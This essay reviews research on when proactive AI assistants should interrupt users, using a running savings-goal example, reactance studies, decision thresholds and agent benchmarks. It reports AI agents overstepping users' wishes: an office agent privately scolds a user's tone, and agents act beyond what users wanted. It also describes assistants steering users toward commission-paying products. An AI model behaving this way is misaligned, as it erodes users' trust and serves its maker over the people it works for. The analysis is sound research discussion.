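Harari and Amir argue that self-threat makes people less willing to accept the help. In the second experiment, the offer raised self-threat by 0.46 points, and each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.47 points less willingness. Self-threat would therefore account for about 0.22 points (0.46 × 0.47) of the 0.50-point fall in willingness, and more than half of the fall would have other causes. The experiments also cannot rule out that people who disliked the help for some other reason then described it as threatening, because Harari and Amir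 varied the kind of help and not self-threat itself.

People's preference for help they want may also explain part of the difference. Participants in the on-request groups read that they had asked for help, so they had reason to suppose that they wanted it. The stories for the other groups included nothing about whether they wanted help.

Diebel and colleagues (2024), whose work Harari and Amir cite in support, also found that help from a proactive AI can make users feel less competent and less satisfied with the system. Feeling less competent differs from feeling less free and may need a different remedy. Telling Nadia that the decision is hers protects her freedom, but she may still take the help as a sign that she can't look after her own money.

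It is hard to say whether a reminder about savings would be more threatening than help with slides. It might be less threatening because Nadia's savings are private, while other people judge a presentation. But most adults expect to manage their own money, and letting a savings goal slip is a more personal failing than leaving a slide unfinished. The participants also imagined only a single encounter with a helper they had never used, so their reactions may differ from those of someone who has used one for a month.

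### Assistants in use

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI "teammate" that Google tried on its own staff for five months. The assistant took part in the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams, and it could file bug reports, comment on drafts, suggest meetings and send private messages without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users and deliberately included both fans and critics, so the interviews show what people liked and disliked, but not how common each view was.

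Reactions to the agent ranged from "lifesaver" to a nuisance that people had to manage or ignore. Some of the strongest objections were to its comments on people's behavior. The agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately messaged the person who made it, objecting to the language and mood. One user said such messages made them feel they had to be "super positive all the time". Another suspected that their team was using its group chat less, and some people moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places the agent could not see. Qadri and colleagues did not measure reactance, but these responses look a lot like indirect restoration. Someone who expects an assistant to comment on her spending could similarly shop where it cannot see.

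Some users resented private messages they did not remember agreeing to. The agent was supposed to message only people on a consent list, and everyone had signed an agreement before it joined their team. One user still said they could not recall anyone on the team accepting private messages. Qadri and colleagues point out that much depends on how a team's administrator explains and sets up the list. Similarly, if Nadia has forgotten in June what she agreed to in January, her permission may not do much to make a reminder welcome unless the assistant mentions that she agreed.

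But one user was glad when the agent told them their work had drifted from the team's plan, which was one of the messages closest to a goal reminder. Another user said that a good project manager calls people out and wanted the agent to do the same. People who felt they had chosen to try the agent were more forgiving of its mistakes, while one who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked its unprompted messages. That user might have accepted more initiative from the agent if it had first earned their trust by responding well to requests.

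A game assistant called PEARL met resistance much faster. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram et al., 2026) tested it with ten people playing a puzzle game about parallel programming, in which several computer processes have to run together. By default, PEARL gave advice every time a player added a link to the board, with no minimum gap between messages, though players could switch this off. Four of the ten complained about the interruptions, including one who said PEARL was "telling me the answer before I asked it". At least five minimized PEARL or stopped using it during play.

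Several of the players who disliked the interruptions valued the same kind of explanation when they asked for it. One pointed out that PEARL gave feedback before they had finished a change. So these players objected more to how the help arrived than to what it contained. But the content was also a problem, since some messages were generic and one referred to a piece the player had already removed. Li and colleagues compared PEARL with a display of other players' solutions, not with a version of PEARL that gave help only on request, so they cannot separate the effect of the interruptions from the effect of these faults.

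In the third study, 13 of the 16 participants agreed that the assistant generally stepped in at appropriate moments, rating that statement at least 5 out of 7. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes the assistant, SpotMe, which followed participants' screens, speech and clicks while they explored public data on deaths involving the police. About every 15 seconds, it chose whether to stay silent, ask if the person wanted help, or help directly.

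One participant still felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when SpotMe spoke while they were forming a thought. At the end, participants chose how far they would let it go on their own computers:

| Most that SpotMe could do | Participants |
|---|---|
| Help directly | 7 |
| Ask first | 4 |
| Stay silent until asked | 2 |
| Depends on the situation | 3 |

Those who allowed direct help did not want it all the time. One said they would switch to having SpotMe ask first if it kept "pinging me over and over again".

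SpotMe may have been rated better partly because it could stay silent, which PEARL couldn't do when someone added a link. But the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. People solving a puzzle for fun have a particular reason to resent being given the answer, whereas many of SpotMe's users were finding their way around an unfamiliar website. SpotMe's users were also in a 90-minute session with researchers present, which may have made them more polite in their ratings.

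Most of SpotMe's users were happy for it to fix a filter or explain a label, but a few were warier of help that could steer their conclusions. One of them turned off SpotMe's interpretations because they did not want an AI to "tell me what to think about these patterns". Reminding Nadia of the nursing course is closer to the help these users were wary of than to fixing a filter.

### Reminders that make people leave

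*The Hidden Costs of Nudging* (2018), by Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert, reports large field experiments in which a charity sent reminders to people on its mailing list. The reminders raised donations but also considerably increased the number of people who unsubscribed.

The reminders could both raise donations and drive people away because recipients differed. Some had meant to give and had forgotten. Others did not want to give, or did not want another message asking them to, and left the mailing list. Damgaard and Gravert estimated that a charity counting only donations would greatly overstate the good the reminders did, because it would miss the harm to the second group.

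Unsubscribing does not prove reactance, since some people may have left because the reminder drew their attention to a list they had been meaning to leave, or because ignoring emails is a small chore. A request for money is also more of an imposition than a sentence about one's own savings. But the experiment shows why a higher average is not enough to justify a reminder, and the losses can build up. If an assistant sends one goal reminder a month, and each leads 2 percent of the remaining users to switch reminders off, about 22 percent will have done so after 12 months.

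Those users may be better off without reminders about flights. But if one switch controls all reminders, they could also lose valuable ones. Nadia might turn reminders off because she is tired of hearing about her savings each time she shops, and then miss a warning that her nursing school deposit is due on Friday. Separate switches for comments on purchases and for deadlines would let her turn off the comments and still get the deadline warnings.

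### What lowers resistance

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, come closest to testing the wording of a goal reminder. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine that they had resolved to change their behavior and were now about to do the opposite. In one scenario, for example, someone has decided to eat more healthily because of high blood pressure but intends to have fast food for dinner. Each participant told a chatbot about their intention in two such scenarios, and it replied in one of three styles:

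- The direct chatbot told people what they should not do and what to do instead, as in "You should save your money instead."
- The polite chatbot made a suggestion, sometimes after saying that it respected the person's choice.
- The third chatbot let a blunt opinion slip, as if by accident, and then corrected itself.

The polite chatbot made people less angry than the direct one, by 0.70 standard deviations, and they felt less threat to their freedom, by 0.77. They also found it more persuasive, by 0.81. The researchers then sorted people's descriptions of how the reply had affected their intentions:

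| Style | No effect | Made them reconsider | Would change their plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Polite | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Accidental slip | 40% | 38% | 22% |

One person said the direct chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This is an example of the boomerang effect, and it shows that an assistant can provoke the effect even when the user knows its advice is correct.

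Several people found the polite chatbot bland, and one said they would probably forget what it had said. The accidental slips were more surprising, and some people enjoyed them, but they made people feel about as angry and threatened as the direct orders did. Trying to soften a reminder with a joke is therefore risky for an assistant.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much wording could improve a real assistant. Few assistants would tell an adult "You should not buy a new larger television," so they have less bluntness to remove. Cox and colleagues show that a polite correction is better received than a rude one, but they had no group in which the chatbot kept its opinion to itself, so they can't show whether a polite correction is better received than silence.

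An assistant can also tell the person that they can refuse. Cox and colleagues describe earlier work by Carpenter and Pascual, who compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder that the person could say no. People found requests with the reminder the least threatening and were the most likely to comply with them. Nadia's assistant could add "It's up to you" after the figure, but for the choice to be real, it would have to show all the fares and not raise the matter again. Even then, some adults might find it odd for software to tell them they are free to spend their own money. A few people thought even the polite chatbot was patronizing, and one compared it to a parent.

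Giving a reason also seems to help. *Don't touch that dial* tested about 500 people's reactions to changes in a smart thermostat's settings. A transparent justification lowered anger by about 0.3 standard deviations and negative thoughts by about 0.4, compared with an opaque one. There was weaker evidence that it made people feel their freedom was less threatened. For a goal reminder, the obvious reason to give is that Nadia asked for it, which would also help if she had forgotten asking.

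Some changes of wording make little difference. In *Message effects on psychological reactance*, people reacted about equally to messages about what they stood to gain and what they stood to lose. In the meta-analysis that Petrova describes, the number of forceful features in a message, such as "must" or an exclamation mark, did not predict how strongly people reacted. A designer therefore can't assume that a reminder won't provoke resistance just because it avoids words like "must".

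Sending fewer messages is a sensible precaution, given the complaints about PEARL and Google's agent, but none of these studies varied only the number of messages. One badly judged comment may do more damage than ten dull ones. Some of the Google users who objected most strongly were reacting to a single private message about someone's tone.

The evidence on offering help instead of giving it automatically is mixed. In Harari and Amir's experiment, an offer was no less threatening than automatic help, yet four of SpotMe's 16 users preferred to be asked first because it left them room to think. An offer also requires an answer, and one SpotMe user expected that responding each time would become tedious. At Google, the agent sometimes suggested a meeting that neither colleague had wanted, and one of them then had the awkward task of declining it. A figure that Nadia can skip doesn't require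 a response.

People also differ in how easily they take offense. Psychologists measure this tendency, called reactance, with statements such as "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion," which appears in *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did considerably better, by 0.79 standard deviations, when therapists were less directive. Therapy is very different from helping someone search for flights, but the finding suggests that no single style of reminder will suit everyone. It is also a reason to let users choose the style themselves, since the people most likely to resent a reminder are also likely to resent an assistant that has classified them as easily offended.

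### Hearing about one's own goal

Brehm's theory gives some support to the idea that Nadia might resent a reminder less because the goal is hers. Advice from someone else sets their wishes against hers, while a reminder of the course only brings back something she already wanted. If the assistant quotes her words, she may also be less likely to think it is imposing its values on her.

But a goal can be hers and still get in the way of what she wants now. Reminding her in June of what she wrote in January can threaten her freedom to take a weekend off or to change her mind about nursing. Unlike a stranger's advice, her own words are also evidence that she is not doing what she said she would. Quoting her could therefore reduce reactance but increase self-threat. Even if she had said it, "You told me this course mattered more to you than anything" would probably hurt more than a general tip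 about saving.

None of the experiments described here compares a reminder of a person's own goal with the same advice from someone else. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed. In the study by Cox and colleagues, people imagined having made the resolution themselves, and blunt messages still made many of them angry. But the resolution was scripted and followed official recommendations, and the chatbot never mentioned that they had made it. The few people who said they would change their plans after a direct message mostly credited the reminder itself rather than its wording.

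The same study compared scenarios about a person's own diet, sleep or money with scenarios about society, such as saving water or voting. Overall, people were about equally angry in both, but they felt guiltier in the personal ones, by 0.27 standard deviations. This fits the idea that a reminder about one's own life causes a different kind of discomfort. However, the scenarios were grouped by topic, so the comparison does not show whose goal people thought each goal was.

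Reminders about people's real goals have also had mixed results. Students often found the Facebook reminders annoying, while the banks' reminders raised average savings, so any backlash among clients was too small to cancel the benefit. Neither experiment included a group that received the same message presented as someone else's advice.

A trial with people who stated a savings goal months earlier could test this directly. When they asked for help with a large purchase, the assistant would randomly do one of four things:

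1. Say nothing about savings.
2. Give the effect of the purchase on the monthly savings target.
3. Give the same figure and quote the user's own statement of the goal.
4. Give the same figure and add that financial advisers recommend putting savings first.

Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether the source of the goal matters, and the second group would show whether quoting people adds anything to the bare figure. The researchers would measure anger, guilt, self-threat and perceived threat to freedom, and check what people bought and whether they switched the reminders off. They would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. The goals would have to be real, because people who have only imagined saving for a course lose nothing when they decide to spend the money.

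## How an assistant can decide when to speak

A reminder about the nursing course could help Nadia or annoy her, and the assistant has to decide whether to give it without knowing which. One common rule is to speak only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. The rule is simple, but the benefit and harm are hard to estimate.

### Horvitz's threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the rule to LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to arrange a meeting or look at their calendar. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and tried to fill in the appointment.

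The same reasoning works for a goal reminder. Nadia either wants the reminder or doesn't, and the assistant either speaks or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Let *U* be how good each outcome is for her, and *p* the probability that she wants the reminder. Then:

value of speaking = *p* × *U*(speak, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(speak, unwanted)

value of silence = *p* × *U*(silent, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(silent, unwanted)

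Only two differences matter for the choice:

- *B*, the benefit of a wanted reminder, is *U*(speak, wanted) − *U*(silent, wanted).
- *C*, the cost of an unwanted reminder, is *U*(silent, unwanted) − *U*(speak, unwanted).

Speaking is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If an unwanted reminder does Nadia 3 units of harm and a wanted one does her 9 units of good, the threshold is 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. At that level, the assistant would annoy her three times for each time it helped, and the harm would equal the benefit. If she has heard about the course so often that another unwanted reminder would do 9 units of harm, the threshold rises to 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5.

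To estimate *p*, assume that Nadia would want the reminder only if she still wants the course, the trip would set her back, and she doesn't already have the course in mind. Suppose the assistant puts the chances of these at 80, 70 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives 0.28. The table compares this with three other situations, all with invented numbers.

| Situation | *p* | *B* | *C* | Threshold | Speak? |
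|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The June trip | 0.28 | 9 | 3 | 0.25 | Yes, barely |
| The same trip after many reminders | 0.28 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | No |
| Her bank account shows she is behind, with nothing set aside for a holiday | 0.40 | 9 | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| The trip would use up Friday's deposit for the nursing school | 0.10 | 97 | 3 | 0.03 | Yes |

In the deposit case, the assistant should speak even if it is 90 percent sure that she is already handling the matter, because so much is at stake if she isn't. The original June trip is much closer to the threshold. If the chance that she still wants the course is 70 percent instead of 80, *p* falls to about 0.245 and the assistant should say nothing. But a mistake this close to the threshold hardly matters, since speaking at 0.28 gains her only 0.28 × 9 − 0.72 × 3 = 0.36.

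The threshold also depends on how the assistant speaks. If the harm to her is 5 for an unwanted question before the fares and 8 for an unwanted message at dinner, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.47. With *p* at 0.28, only the sentence under the fares meets its threshold. But a message on payday might be worth more than 9 to her, which would lower its threshold.

### Waiting and asking

An assistant that says nothing now can still speak later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that help without being asked, counts that later chance as part of the value of silence. So the assistant has to compare speaking now with the best it could do by waiting.

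Suppose the bank account shows that Nadia is behind, so *p* is 0.4. Speaking at once is worth 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If the assistant waits until she has picked a flight, what she types in the meantime may reveal whether she has forgotten the course. But by then she is looking forward to the trip, so a wanted reminder is worth only 6 instead of 9. If the assistant has learned for certain whether she wants a reminder, it will never send an unwanted one, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, which is more than speaking at once. If there is a 50 percent chance that she books a nonrefundable ticket first, waiting is worth only 1.2, and speaking at once is better.

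LookOut also timed its help, waiting a few seconds before offering it. Horvitz found in his studies that people reading longer emails wanted more time before they accepted help with their calendars, so LookOut waited longer when the message was longer.

A program can also ask first. Suppose that, compared with staying silent, opening the calendar is worth +9 if the user wants it and −9 if she doesn't, while asking is worth +6 if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, the best choice is to stay silent when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.7, and open the calendar when it is above 0.7.

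Asking helps less with a goal reminder, because the question is already a reminder. It makes more sense to ask in January, before there is a trip to discuss. Suppose one user in five would welcome a reminder at every large purchase, the others would never want one, and everybody makes five large purchases a year. With *B* at 9 and *C* at 3, the average user's gain over the year is:

- 0 if the assistant never speaks
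- 5 × (0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 3) = −3 if it always speaks
- 0.2 × 5 × 9 − 3 = 6 if it asks everyone once, at a cost of 3 each, and then reminds only those who say yes

This is a good argument for advance permission, and it doesn't rely on an objection to paternalism. But it assumes that people can predict what they will want, and many of the Philippine savers who chose their own penalties could not. Tang and colleagues also point out that the information from a question is useful only if the answer could change what the system does. If an assistant will send Nadia reminders whatever she replies, it shouldn't ask her the question.

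A quieter signal can also make a wrong guess less disruptive. LookOut had a manual setting in which, instead of acting, it put a red check mark on its icon, and the user could point at the icon to see what it would have done. An assistant could put a similar mark beside Nadia's fares. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent for group discussions that could either speak up or raise a hand and wait for permission. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when it spoke up and 4.70 when it raised a hand. Hand-raising always came second, so the higher rating may reflect participants getting used to the agent.

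### Who sets the numbers

Someone has to choose *B* and *C*. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly. Few people could say whether an unwanted reminder should count as a 3 or a 4, but most could choose between "only if you're nearly certain I've forgotten" and "whenever it might help". If they choose nothing, the company's defaults apply, which reflect a judgment about how much people's peace and quiet matters compared with their plans.

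The defaults also help some users while annoying others. Suppose 100 users are in Nadia's position and 30 of them would welcome a reminder. Reminding all 100 produces 30 × 9 = 270 in benefit and 70 × 3 = 210 in annoyance, so under the rule, the assistant should remind them all. One person might accept that ratio over a year of her own reminders, because the useful ones help her. It is harder to justify to someone who never wants reminders and gets them only because they help other people. An easily found off switch would address most of this complaint.

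The rule also cannot solve the problem of changed goals, because it does not determine which of Nadia's valuations counts when she would have given one answer in January and gives another in June.

Some people would object to weighing the harm of an interruption against its benefit at all. If Nadia has a right not to be interrupted, the assistant violates it even when the benefit is greater, just as it would be wrong to read her diary even if the reader enjoyed it more than she minded.

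Tang and colleagues build part of this idea into their model. They weigh the burden of an interruption against its benefit, and they can also cap the total burden, as Nadia does with her limit of two reminders a month. But the system rules out everything the user has not authorized before it compares benefits, so no benefit can justify an unauthorized action. It also has to verify permission rather than infer it from behavior, so if Nadia taps on three reminders in a row, that doesn't count as agreeing to a fourth.

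I doubt that there is an absolute right not to be interrupted, since it would forbid the warning about Friday's deposit. A right to have a refusal respected is much more plausible. Until Nadia has said something about reminders, the assistant should weigh the drawbacks of interrupting her against the benefits. Once she has said "drop it", calculating an unusually large *B* doesn't justify bringing the course up again. She would have to say beforehand whether "drop it" covers deadlines too.

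### No agreed outcome to learn from

LookOut could check its prediction by recording whether the user opened her calendar soon after reading the email, and it kept the result for later training. An assistant can't check a goal reminder this way, because Nadia's decision about the trip doesn't show whether the reminder helped her.

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An surveys always-on assistants and identifies this as the main gap. An uses the same rule as Horvitz. Researchers who studied interruptions between 1999 and 2017 carefully worked out how much an interruption disrupts the user, but their software could do little after interrupting. The builders of recent AI agents have capable software but have rediscovered only parts of that work, such as penalties for false alarms.

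Mobile health programs can learn when to prompt users because they randomize prompts and measure an accepted short-term outcome, such as step counts. There is no agreed equivalent for a general-purpose assistant, so developers have no shared, validated reward for training one by trial and error.

Developers could reward an assistant whenever users accept its suggestions, but Tang and colleagues point out that it would then get feedback only on the suggestions it makes. When it stays silent, it gets no information about whether the user needed help. Training on acceptance therefore teaches it to speak when people are likely to say yes, and it may neglect people who would have gained more from its help. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues estimate the probability that a user needs help separately from the probability that she will accept it, and their system speaks only when the two together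 justify it. This is an improvement, but someone must first label examples of need for the system to learn from.

Researchers can do better where the task has a checkable result. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant that offers suggestions without being asked, and compared several versions of it in a randomized experiment. They found that the proactive versions generally helped programmers complete more tasks and improved their experience, and that the timing of suggestions changed how people worked with the assistant. Developers can therefore count finished tasks to test how often an assistant should make suggestions. But programmers in such a study want to finish the task in front of them, so the experiment didn't have to deal with users whose long-term goals had changed.

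There is almost no evidence about long-term effects on people. Tang and colleagues tabulated 13 representative benchmarks and studies of proactive help. Eleven measured no outcomes for human users, and the other two covered only short sessions. One of the two put an assistant into real classes with 1,508 students for a semester, but it did not link questions to individual students, so nobody could follow a student's progress.

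Even a correct and useful action can do harm that a count of finished tasks would miss. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separates three aims: doing useful work, doing it at the right time, and keeping the user's trust. The paper reports tests of 23 combinations of models and supporting software on simulated users over seven to ten simulated days. Doing the work well correlated only weakly with timing it well (0.31) and with staying within the limits each user preferred (0.34).

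They also asked 30 people to react to scenarios. Trust fell sharply after just one occasion when an agent went further than the person wanted, even if the result was correct, and it did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the behavior they preferred. If Nadia reacts the same way, the 3 points for an unwanted reminder are too low, because they cover her irritation that evening but not the useful reminders she will later ignore or switch off.

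### How well models judge the moment

The largest test on real computer use gave weak results. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected over 500 hours of screen recordings from volunteers, mostly students. The recordings contained 28,528 events, a quarter of which involved a language model. The tested models saw the previous five minutes of activity and had to judge whether the person needed help at that moment. The researchers counted moments when people turned to a language model as times they needed help, and compared them with similar moments when people didn't.

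| Model | Accuracy | Share of its interventions that were right | Share of needs it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% |

A coin toss would be right about half the time. GPT-4o mini did little better because it predicted that people needed help in nearly every case. Training on 741 real examples raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 57.3 to 74.0 percent, while training on the same number of AI-written examples raised it only to 62.1 percent. These models are all old now, and newer ones may well do better without this training.

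The scores would be worse in daily life, where most moments call for no help. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 imply that it also spoke at 52 percent of the moments when nobody needed it. Suppose a user wants help at 50 moments out of 1,000. At the same rates, the model would speak at 41 of those and at about 497 of the other 950, so only one intervention in 13 would be welcome, far below Nadia's threshold of one in four. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult comparison moments, but it shows why a model that passes a balanced test can still interrupt users too often.

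The labels are a more serious problem for goal reminders. People who open a chatbot want help, but they may not want it unasked. Someone who has forgotten about nursing school won't open a chatbot to ask about it, so the benchmark would record that she needs nothing. The survey by Tang and colleagues, which shares three authors with ProAgentBench, acknowledges that the labels are only a proxy for need.

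In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants hold 35 group chats about research or about planning trips and events. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added and marked the best place for each. The researchers then tested where 15 recent models, in 28 configurations, would place the same messages.

| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's ideal moment | Too early for everyone |
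|---|---|---|
| Models that could read the whole chat | 57.8% | not given |
| Models following the chat live | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders following the chat live | 23.7% | 39.7% |

The models' results varied widely around the average. The best model in the live test, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched an ideal moment 32.8 percent of the time, more often than the human outsiders did. The participants themselves chose the same ideal moment for only 30 percent of the messages.

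The models' written reasoning helps explain why they spoke too soon. In 93 percent of cases, their only stated reason for speaking was that the message was relevant at that point, and they almost never considered whether a better moment might come later. A savings goal becomes relevant as soon as Nadia mentions flights, so a model that reasons this way would bring it up immediately. The test provides little evidence about whether a model should speak at all, because the participants had written the messages to be useful and rarely marked one as unwanted.

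An assistant may not need a language model to decide when to speak. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a very small model, with 1.16 million parameters, on records of the order in which people used files, programs and web pages. The model determines whether to run a language model and passes it the files and pages that seem relevant. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event and runs on an ordinary laptop.

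The small model was better than any of the language models in the comparison at ranking moments when people needed help above moments when they didn't. It led by 7 points on area under the curve, where random ranking scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. Adding it to 14 language models improved the quality of their suggestions by an average of 16.7 points on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both false alarms and missed opportunities.

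Timing accounted for less than half of that improvement. When the researchers had the language models make a suggestion at every event but kept the rest of the system the same, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. In the training data, help was needed at more moments than not, so constant suggestions may do less harm there than on a normal evening.

A small model like this could detect with little computation that Nadia is on a booking site. It has no obvious way to detect that a flight conflicts with a nursing course, because that takes some understanding of her plans. A sensible design might use a simple check to detect large purchases, and run a language model only when it finds one, to assess whether the purchase conflicts with the user's goal.

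### Holding on to a goal under pressure

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a benchmark relevant to what happens if the assistant mentions the course and Nadia argues. Each of its 250 scenarios, written by GPT-4o, sets a user's long-term goal against something the user would prefer now. In one, the user wants to avoid injury but likes extreme workouts.

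In the main test, one copy of the model Qwen3 235B gave advice while another played a user who pushed back for ten rounds, asking for shortcuts and reassurance. After each round, a third model judged whether the advice still served the user's goal. The researchers estimated that the odds of the adviser siding with the user's immediate preference grew by about 40 percent with each round. A short profile of the user made no clear difference, but the adviser gave in significantly more often when the user argued from personal experience.

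This is one model talking to a copy of itself, so real users might have more or less influence. The adviser also received the goal, the relevant facts and the reasons to resist. GoalPref-Bench therefore tests whether a model sticks to a goal it was told to serve, not whether it would raise one on its own.

It is also debatable whether giving in is always a failure. The scenarios stipulate that the user genuinely wants the long-term goal, but Nadia's assistant doesn't know whether she does. If she says ten times that she would rather see her sister, an assistant that keeps arguing is a nuisance. Her assistant can accept that she is going and book the flights, but it should not agree that 900 euros will make no difference to her savings.

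### Goals that are out of date or out of place

An assistant can choose a perfect moment to mention something that is no longer true. *STALE*, a benchmark of 400 scenarios, tests whether models notice when later news makes an earlier memory invalid without saying so. In an example from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a user says that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. He never says that he has stopped cycling. Each scenario comes with three tests:

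- asking directly whether the user still cycles to work
- asking for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides every day", to see whether the model corrects the mistake
- asking for this week's commute plan without mentioning bikes or legs

The best system got 55.2 percent right. The systems tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several newer models have come out since. The tested models often found the newer information but didn't act on it.

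Nadia might tell her assistant in April that she has signed a three-year contract as a hotel manager, without mentioning nursing. A person would at least wonder whether she still wanted to take the course. An assistant that made the same connection might lower its estimate of that chance from 80 percent to 40, which would halve *p* to 0.14 and keep the assistant silent. An assistant that stores the contract and the course as unrelated facts will remind her anyway. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks related memories whenever new information arrives, and their early results suggest the approach is promising. Nadia's review dates in May and September serve a similar purpose without relying on the assistant to draw the right conclusion.

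The assistant needs even more caution with goals it inferred. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Nadia ever had the goal, and everything else is as it was in June, *p* falls from 0.28 to about 0.17. The harm from an unwanted reminder is probably also greater than 3 when it reveals that the assistant has been drawing conclusions about her life. The simplest safeguard is to record whether she stated a goal or the assistant guessed it.

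Remembered facts can also be true and still not belong in the conversation. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, wrote 1,700 test questions to measure excessive personalization. Some had nothing to do with what the system remembered about the user. Others only seemed related, as when Nadia asks about nurses' shifts for a short story she is writing. A third kind referred to things the user had never told the system, to see whether it would play along. These are the scores for GPT-4o mini with different memory systems, where 100 is best:

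| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Seemingly related questions | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Simple retrieval | 78 | 59 | 27 |
| Mem0 | 48 | 46 | 22 |
| MemU | 38 | 37 | 22 |
| MEMOS | 43 | 37 | 23 |

The perfect scores in the top row mean little, since a model without memories has nothing personal to bring up. Among the memory systems, the elaborate ones, which summarize a user's history or build a profile, intruded more than simple retrieval. Across all the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26 to 61 percent.

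Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to memory systems' searches, which return something even when nothing fits. After adjusting for length, the language model then gives the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as it gives the question. Filtering the memories after retrieval helped somewhat but often made the assistant worse at using them when it should.

*OP-Bench* might well count a sentence about the nursing course below Nadia's fares as an error, because her request didn't call for anything personal. OpenAI's resignation-letter example instead treats leaving out the user's savings goal as a mistake. A developer could train an assistant to meet either standard and still not know which one Nadia would prefer.

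Her written terms avoid some of these mistakes. The assistant looks up the savings plan only when she is buying something above 200 euros, so it doesn't have to search its memory for something personal at every request. It can still be wrong about the plan, which is another reason to mention that she asked for the reminder in January.

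## Whose interests an interruption serves

Even if Nadia asked for a reminder and it comes at a good moment, the company can gain from it in ways that don't help her save. A reminder sent on a day when she hasn't opened the assistant brings her back to it. Her reply may give the company new information, such as that her sister is paying for the trip, and she may buy something once she is in the conversation. The reminder can still be good for her, but the company then has reasons to send it that have nothing to do with nursing.

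### Two messages about saving

Suppose that at the start of July Nadia has 3,000 euros in an account that pays no interest. Her assistant could send her either of these messages:

1. You have 3,000 euros. To reach 6,000 by December, you need to save 500 a month.
2. You have 3,000 euros. You could reach 6,000 sooner by moving it to this bank's savings account, which pays 3 percent.

The bank in the second message pays the assistant's maker 60 euros for each new customer. Nadia would earn about 45 euros in interest there by the end of the year, so the message is useful to her. But another bank, which pays no commission, offers 3.5 percent, and she would earn 52.50 euros there. The recommendation therefore leaves her 7.50 euros worse off than the best advice would, a difference she would probably never notice, while the company makes 60 euros. If a million people in her position followed the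 same advice, together they would earn 7.5 million euros less.

Both messages are accurate and mention her goal. She can't tell from the second whether the company chose the account because it suited her or because of the commission. She may also be less suspicious of it than of an ordinary advertisement, since it starts from something she said she wanted.

The way a company earns money can also affect which reminders its assistant leaves out. Suppose it earns 2 percent of whatever its assistant sells, which is 18 euros on Nadia's 900-euro weekend. If one savings reminder in ten stops a booking like hers, each reminder costs the company 1.80 euros on average. A team that tests versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the most sales will drop the reminders, even if nobody decides to keep quiet about people's savings.

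When an assistant's maker earns money from sales, silence during a purchase is the profitable choice, though people who think an assistant should wait to be asked tend to see it as neutral. On other days, sending a message can be more profitable than silence because it can lead to a sale that would not otherwise have happened. A company that decided when to interrupt based on income would therefore send Nadia too many messages about things to buy and too few about reasons not to buy them.

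### How companies charge for proactive assistants

Customers pay for OpenAI's dots through their ChatGPT subscriptions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Ortiz that OpenAI offered dots first on the most expensive plan partly because they need so much computing. OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan in December without raising the price.

Nadia pays a fixed monthly price, so OpenAI earns nothing extra when she books a flight, and every message its software writes adds to its computing bill. But OpenAI needs her to renew, which gives it a reason to make the dot useful and to make sure she notices that it is. She is more likely to notice a reminder than work done silently. OpenAI would have a more direct interest in her spending if it took a share of purchases made through Wallet.

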